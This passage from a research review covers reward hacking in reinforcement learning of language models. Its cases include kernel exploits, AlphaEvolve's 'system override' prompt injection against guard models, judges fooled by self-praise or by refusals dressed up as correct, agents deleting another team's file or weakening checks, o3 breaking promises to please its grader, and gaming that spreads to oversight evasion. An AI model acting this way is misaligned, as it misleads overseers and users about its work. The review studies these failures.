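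Liu and colleagues tested how a check affects learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with the record of running kernels and once without it, and applied the check to both versions during evaluation. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps. The model trained with it kept improving for much longer and performed much better by the end. This is direct evidence that exploits can displace learning under a continuous score, though it comes from a single model and task.

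In a larger, 14-billion-parameter version trained with the check, the share of exploits on one set of test problems fell from about 20% to 3%. On a second set, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model. AutoTriton's developers had required only that the code contain Triton's marker for a kernel, so code could pass even if its kernel never ran. These percentages probably come from the check itself, in which case they leave out kernels that run but do nothing.

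### Real kernels that barely help

Even with the check, Dr. Kernel's training stalled in another way. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. This was the lazy optimisation seen in Kevin's training. In one example, the model's kernel replaced only a sum and accounted for less than 0.2% of the running time.

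Lazy optimisation is closer to the safe answers that can take over training than to falsifying a result, and the reward encouraged it. A correct kernel scored 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, and an incorrect one scored 0. A lazy kernel that matched the reference's speed therefore scored 2, and an ambitious one that ran twice as fast scored 3. The ambitious attempt scores higher on average only if it works more than two-thirds of the time.

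Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. Fixing the instability made learning smoother but didn't improve peak performance. They then added a third term to the reward, the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded training examples in which this share was below 30%, along with some between 30% and 40%. These changes raised the proportion of kernels that were 1.2 times as fast. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, that proportion was 20.0% on the main test set, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

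The new term can reward a program for doing more of its work in the model's kernels even when the program is slower. A lazy kernel at the reference's speed earns about 2, while a program that does 86% of its work in the model's kernels but runs at only 0.6 times the reference's speed earns 1 + 0.6 + 0.86 = 2.46. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup will dominate because the share can't exceed 1, but most speedups were also close to 1. The results suggest that this incentive had limited effect on training, since more kernels became substantially faster.

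The choice of reference matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels against ordinary PyTorch, then against PyTorch with its compiler switched on. The share that were at least 1.2 times as fast fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. For the untrained GPT-5, it fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. An operator can switch on the compiler without a model, so the second set of figures is much closer to the intended value.

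### Searching for mathematical objects

Mathematical scores don't depend on hardware as timings do, but a program often has to approximate the quantity a mathematician cares about, and a search can exploit the approximation. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this. They mention two common sources of trouble: unreliable answers from cheap language models, and evaluators that test only selected points when a condition should hold everywhere. For instance, if a function must never be negative, an evaluator that checks 1,000 points can miss a dip below zero between two of them.

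The clearest case was the first problem they tried. It asks for a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large however far the copy moves, up to a distance of 1. The score is

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

Mathematicians had found a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and scored above the proven limit.

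This error was found because of a theorem that no valid score can exceed 0.411. The operator of a computing cluster has no such theorem about schedules. Even in mathematics, a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery until someone recalculated it.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This should remove the exploit entirely, because a program can calculate the overlaps of such functions exactly, with nothing hidden between the sample points. They didn't test this restriction on the problem, but it worked on several related ones. In one, it helped AlphaEvolve lower the best known upper bound on a constant from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

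Restricting the outputs has a drawback, as it did for GPU kernels. In a problem about how often points can lie on lines, ordinary computer arithmetic can't be used to check whether a point is exactly on a line. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the check exact, but some arrangements of points and lines can't meet these restrictions, so the search can't find them.

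When exact checking is possible but slow, a developer can trade some accuracy for speed. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team tried both a fast evaluator that made rounding errors and a slower one that used exact fractions. They also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 and could guarantee at least 1.81. Even the guaranteed volume is larger than their figures for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

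### Trivial solutions and near misses

AlphaEvolve sometimes produced trivial solutions that scored well. One problem asks whether a convex polygon can have, for every corner, four other corners at the same distance from it. A search that minimises the differences between distances can get the error close to zero by crowding several corners together, since points that nearly coincide are nearly the same distance from any other point. To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons where every corner had three others at the same distance, but none where every corner had four.

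Narrow tests can reward a program that doesn't generalize, even when every score is correct. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt specified a method that worked on square grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that produced the best tiling for all the tested sizes. On other sizes, one of these programs sometimes matched the best tiling and sometimes fell short.

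Continuous scores have a clear benefit in this kind of search. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. The obvious score is the number of pairs that touch. Georgiev and colleagues instead minimised

$$\sum_{i,j}(2-d_{ij})^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the central lines of cylinders $i$ and $j$, which is exactly 2 when they touch. If two lines are 2.1 apart, moving them to 2.05 cuts that pair's contribution from 0.01 to 0.0025. The number of touching pairs wouldn't change, so a search that relied on it would get no sign of progress.

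With the continuous score, AlphaEvolve reduced the total for seven cylinders to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours, close enough to zero for mathematicians to apply known methods of proving that an exact solution exists. An earlier team had needed months of computing time to prove this for its own solutions. For eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible. Georgiev and colleagues say that the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, though they give no figures for a search that counted touching pairs.

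The team also had to guard the continuous score against rounding errors. Two almost parallel lines may come closest to each other very far away, where these errors are large. A search could lower its total by exploiting them, so the team required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

### Programs that can talk to a language model

In two further experiments, the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote could send questions to cheap language models. One task was to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to learn the function's value at a point, or pay more to send a simple question to a language model that had access to the function and instructions not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found wordings that led the model to repeat the formula, and the best programs just obtained it as quickly as possible. The researchers stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no"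 as replies. The answers were still often wrong, especially for complicated functions.

The other task was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one was truthful only about a particular door. Language models played the guards. A program could ask two yes/no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 against guards who follow the rules. The strategy scored only $83 because the models couldn't reliably answer a question about how they would answer another question.

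Clearer wording raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve then used prompt injection, which means inserting new instructions into a model's input. Its final program told the guard that a system override had suspended its personality and that it must now tell the truth. This scored the full $110 but would be useless against a guard who followed the rules. The verifier had undervalued a perfect solution, and the search used an exploit to gain the rest of the score.

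## What happens when a language model gives the score?

No timer or exact calculation can score a medical answer or a short story, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The model being trained writes what the judge reads, so it can learn to influence the judge, as AlphaEvolve's program did with the puzzle guards.

### How marks become a score

A rubric turns a judge's yes/no marks into a score. With the simple formula in *Rubric Dropout* (2026),

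$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks about a sprained ankle, and the answer gives sensible advice but also recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and ice | 4 | Met | Met |
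| Names two signs that call for a doctor (the answer names one) | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how long recovery takes | 2 | Met | Met |
| Contains no false medical claims | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

A doctor might rate this answer at 0.1 because of the dose. The lenient judge's score error is then 0.8, with 0.3 coming from the judge and 0.5 from the rubric. A perfect judge would still have a score error of 0.5, because the correct score under this rubric is 0.6.

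A judge can also give one overall mark. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges that mark answers from 0 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to each possible mark, and the paper uses the average weighted by these probabilities, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, as a continuous reward. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, the reward is 7.4. Another answer with chances of 90% and 10% gets 7.1, although 7 is the most likely mark for both.

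### What a weak judge lets through

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they used a cheap, fairly weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. As a check, three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

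Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three models on the panel rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly refused before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
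| Weak | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The error rates before training look milder than they are because they are shares of all criteria. The untrained model's medical answers met only about 29% of the criteria, and the weak judge wrongly credited another 10.3%, so nearly a third of the judge's credits were wrong before training began.

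The model did learn something from the weak judge. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising until near the end. The levelling of the panel's scores suggests that the share of wrong credits rose partly because right credits became rarer. That share rose by a similar amount, about 25 percentage points, in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

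The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit for part of a requirement, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that was not what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same. An ordinary lenient examiner makes the same kinds of mistakes, so a developer who reads a few marked answers could easily miss them.

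The panel is an imperfect check. On answers that human experts had marked, the strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credit the panel counted as wrong may have been correct. Models from different developers also tend to make the same errors. One study in the review by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run per setting. Still, the gap between the weak and strong judges is large and appears in both subjects.

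### A better judge with the same rubric

The most important result comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where the three panel models compared the model's answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

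| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this result. About 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. After training, the answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. After weighting, the first change adds about 13 percentage points to the score and the second subtracts about 0.2. The answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims.

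A rubric's author can easily list facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way the answer might mislead. Even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded the longer answers.

The overall rating fell less with the strong judge. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

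The 78.4% figure depends partly on what the judges without a rubric were looking for. Their instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that standard, but it favours the untrained model's strengths, and no doctors made the comparison. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 questions where a majority picked a winner both with and without the rubric. HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria, which fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it by retraining with reweighted rubrics.

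Other rubric faults vary in severity. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less harm. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training.

### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge has several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The feature was certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a set format. They used each feature on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering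 medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |
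| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Set format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Blessings | Instructions | Not given | Never |
| Set format | Medical | Not given | Never |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in answers that failed the task. Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the feature accompanied good answers. The trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' pass/fail experiments followed a similar pattern, though phrases that accompanied bad arithmetic could fade. Here, the bonus stayed at 0.5 however good the answers became, which may be why the model took up self-praise even after 460 steps.

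Wang and colleagues think the model never exploited the last two biases because the features were rare in those tasks. They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in some runs, and features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge. Once exploitation began, every feature spread quickly except the set format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when told to. The link between a feature's odds ratio and how long it took to emerge is only suggestive, because it rests on six exploited biases with one main run for each.

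Self-praise did the most damage. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the same model scored 10.5 after training with the self-praise bonus, slightly above its original 10.3, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would not have seen the decline.

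### Judges that reason before marking

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons in writing before giving a score. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores.

When models were trained with judges that scored without reasoning, their scores from those judges approached the maximum of 9, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither rubrics nor a KL penalty prevented it. With some reasoning judges, the scores from the reference judge kept rising.

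| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge (100 = perfect) | Did the reference judge's scores hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on marks only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

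Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore predicted training results poorly, because the judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest appeared to succeed.

The success was false in at least one case. The researchers read the answers of a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the model refused ordinary requests, including one for an essay on good habits, then added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across more than 100 answers. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but that judge still missed it.

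The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a newer version of Arena-Hard. The Llama model won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a higher rate than the much stronger Gemini 2.5. It won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, won 86.2% on them with similar tricks. Models built on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

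The smaller judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. An answer that wrongly earned a high score from a small judge would then earn one from the reference judge too, which would explain why the reference judge's scores didn't rise when the small judge had learned from scores alone. The reference judge was the oracle reward in this experiment, and people found the exploit only by reading the answers.

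### Judges that approve almost anything

Some judges approve answers that are empty or consist of a stock phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same short formula, and another experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Larger judges were not reliably safer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that judges of mathematics are easy to exploit if they are prompted but not trained for the job. Developers can train a judge to reject the cases they know about.

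A model must first find such a weakness by chance before it can learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge that accepted any answer with a particular layout fault. In one run, the model began to exploit the fault at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned the exploit. The judges in that work and in the two collapses gave pass/fail verdicts.

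### What finer marks gain

A judge's continuous scores can also speed up learning. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the average mark on a 20-level scale from the model's probabilities, much as Liu and colleagues did on a ten-level scale. When an ordinary judge compared pairs of attempts at computer tasks, 26.7% of the comparisons were ties, but the average marks produced none.

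Breaking ties creates some new errors. In one example, two attempts at speeding up a database query looked similar, but only one was correct. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-level scale scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With the finer score, the correct attempt came out ahead 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. If a tie counts as half an error, the selection error fell from 0.44 to 0.23. But under GRPO, even a tiny score advantage for the incorrect attempt can do more harm than a tie.

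Kwok and colleagues added the finer scores to rewards for actual success. In a simulated robot task, the model needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach a given success rate, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. In mathematics, the gain was only about 1.1 times. The robot results are averages over five runs, and the mathematics results are averages over three.

The researchers measured both results by true success, so gaming severe enough to reduce success would have shown up. They did not compare the judge's scores with those of a more trustworthy judge during training, so milder gaming could have gone unnoticed. Unlike in the rubric and reasoning-judge studies, the judge was also never the only source of reward.

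In mathematics, the judge's score had a weight of only 0.1, but it can still supply most of the difference in reward between answers when all 16 in a group are wrong, as the small bonus did in Wang's household tasks. The robot experiment was better protected because, by default, only successful attempts received the judge's extra reward.

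## How often do current models game fallible graders, and does the habit spread?

Tests of released models have found gaming in under 1% to 95% of attempts, depending on the model, the tasks and the prompt. Nearly all these tests record only whether a model cheated, even when the task is scored on a scale, so they don't measure how much the cheating distorts the score.

### The newest models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that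 had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from the tracker's front page.

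| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A low average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. The average also doesn't separate continuous-score tasks from pass/fail ones. Freed space is continuous, like a schedule's finishing time, but other scenarios may be pass/fail.

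The GSO benchmark has a more clearly continuous goal, which is to make existing code run faster. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that a GPT-5 judge classed an average of 30% of each model's solutions as hacks, though correctness tests caught many of them. NVIDIA rejected a smaller share of submissions to its kernel benchmark for exploits, 14.5%, but the models, tasks and definitions all differ.

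In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. It used a language model to read each run and flag cheating, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting exploits whose use a program can detect.

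### Earlier 2026 models

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects results from many groups. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The selection leans towards alarming cases, but the review cites a source for each one and includes results that point the other way. Three of its figures show how much depends on what a study counts:

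- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode.
- Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs had retrieved a known solution.
- Transluce, a research lab, examined coding sessions with real users, where agents sometimes oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

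The first figure is a share of attempts, the second a share of successes and the third a share of sessions, so comparing them doesn't show which model cheats most. SWE-bench Pro is also pass/fail, so a copied repair can't score higher than an original one that passes.

Rogero found no consistent link between capability and cheating. More capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's tests, except for GPT models, and on ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Rogero reports that models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Similarly, Kevin copied the reference early in training, when that was probably the only way a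 weak model could earn a reward.

### Eight ways to tempt a model

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) went beyond coding and tested models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action scores well.

| Setting | What counts as gaming | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholds the feedback link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones | Rating on a scale |
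| Email assistant | Hides an email about a replacement for itself more often than one about a different tool | Implied rating |
| Sales | Reaches a quota by logging an invalid sale | Sales total with a threshold |
| Multiple choice (two settings) | Picks a wrong or harmful option that the prompt says will score well | Stated reward |
| Data entry | Makes up a summary of a missing article | Pass/fail format check |
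| Coding (easy and hard) | Passes every test, including one that expects a wrong output | Pass/fail tests |

Every model gamed most of the settings at least occasionally. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In the first two settings, the rate is the difference between two conditions. For example, a model that withheld the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones would have a rate of 20%. Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, who built the tests, set negative differences to zero, so chance can give a small positive rate to a model that isn't gaming the grader.

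They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the models before this training often couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

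Telling models not to use the specific exploit cut gaming almost to zero in the sales setting but did much less in coding. The operator also has to know the exploit in advance to write such a prompt. More general instructions may be less effective. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. In a table Rogero reproduces from it, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, still 80% after "Please do not cheat", and 95% after a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

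### Less cheating, or better guesses about the grader?

The best evidence that cheating has fallen comes from comparing models on the same test. On Gray Swan's scenarios, both Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the comparison is imperfect because Flash models are Google's cheaper line. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking*, Dunn and colleagues tested models on tasks where gaming required causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini gamed more than half of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 gamed fewer than 10%. Dunn and colleagues attribute the drop partly to deliberate efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic. But Gemini 3 Pro, also one of the newer models, gamed more than half.

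The other possibility is that models have become better at predicting what graders reward. A model that optimizes only for its grader's approval will behave honestly whenever it predicts that the grader will check for honesty, so its cheating rate on a test for cheating would be low, like an honest model's.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers. They changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. To do this, they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other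 set swaps these preferences. The first set should make the model more honest if it follows its developers, and the second should do so if it follows the grader.

The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

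| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version did what it expected the grader to reward, even against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. It did the same in a second test, where it could falsify a regulatory report.

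Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R$ is the share of programs with a given style, they measured the model's preference for the grader's wishes as

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where the grader prefers the style in the first case, and the other authority prefers it in the second. This log-odds scale keeps a feature that is already very common or very rare from hiding an effect. On the same scale, the promise-breaking gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Across 14 coding evaluations and four versions of o3, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law trended upward during training. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed little.

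This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. But the evidence comes from one training run, mostly short tasks, and a method that needed a lot of adjustment. When the researchers tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, the method wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader in three of four evaluations. They didn't test any of the newest models, so the results can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% comes from honesty or from a good guess about Gray Swan's grader.

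Low gaming rates are even harder to interpret when models suspect a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Dunn and colleagues read 15 reasoning samples from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the task an alignment test in ten of its samples, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in eight. Such suspicion can discourage or encourage gaming. Claude tended to stress ethical behaviour, while Gemini often reasoned that simulated harm doesn't matter and went for the reward.

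Visible cheating has probably fallen in some developers' newest models, but nobody has shown that it would stay low on work that doesn't look like a test.

### Does learning one exploit teach others?

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether a program really worked. In one type, the faulty verifier computed the expected answers from the same inputs it gave the program, so the program could replace those inputs with easy cases. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then testing them on the other 13.

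When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%, so the models differed mainly in how readily they used exploits. Smaller Qwen models were also very slow to learn gaming under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Because research on verifier errors relies heavily on Qwen models, it may underestimate how easily exploits spread in other model families.

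Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference between model families. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS model to 86 in the trained one, but only from 2 to 15 in the Kimi model. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than editing them.

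Dunn and colleagues asked whether minor gaming leads to serious gaming. They had a language model write 8,993 tasks, each with an explanation of how it would be scored. In one, a drone surveys a burned warehouse and earns a point for every hotspot its camera detects, with no upper limit. The drone carries a welding torch, so the model doing the task can raise its continuous score by starting fires, then delete the torch from the log to avoid a 100-point penalty.

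The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks where gaming did only minor harm, such as giving a poor weather forecast. They then tested it on tasks where gaming required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

| Oversight in the training tasks | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|
| In half of them | 28% | 78% |
| In none | 23% | 50% |

The second result is more surprising because the model had seen no examples of evading oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant increase in that case. The two starting rates come from the same model under the same conditions, so a few points of either increase could be noise.

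The increases are large, but the test conditions favoured them. The same process generated the training and test tasks, and every prompt explained the reward and how to game it. GPT-4.1 may have been playing the part of a reward-maximising agent. It also learned by copying finished examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to discover an exploit before training can reinforce it. Human checkers found that 22 of 25 gameable tasks worked as intended, but only 16 of 25 tasks meant to be impossible to game did, which makes it less certain that the model games tasks only when doing so raises its reward.

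An earlier experiment that did use reinforcement learning found a much smaller effect. Dunn and colleagues recount that researchers trained a version of Claude 2 on a series of increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. The model later overwrote its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, compared with none of 100,000 before training. Exploits can therefore spread under reinforcement learning too, but the 78% figure is a poor guide to how often they will.

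## Which reward formulas are harder to exploit?

A verifier measures something, such as a running time, and a formula turns the measurement into a reward. The choice of formula determines how much reward a false measurement produces, though no formula can correct the measurement itself.

### Four formulas and one faked time

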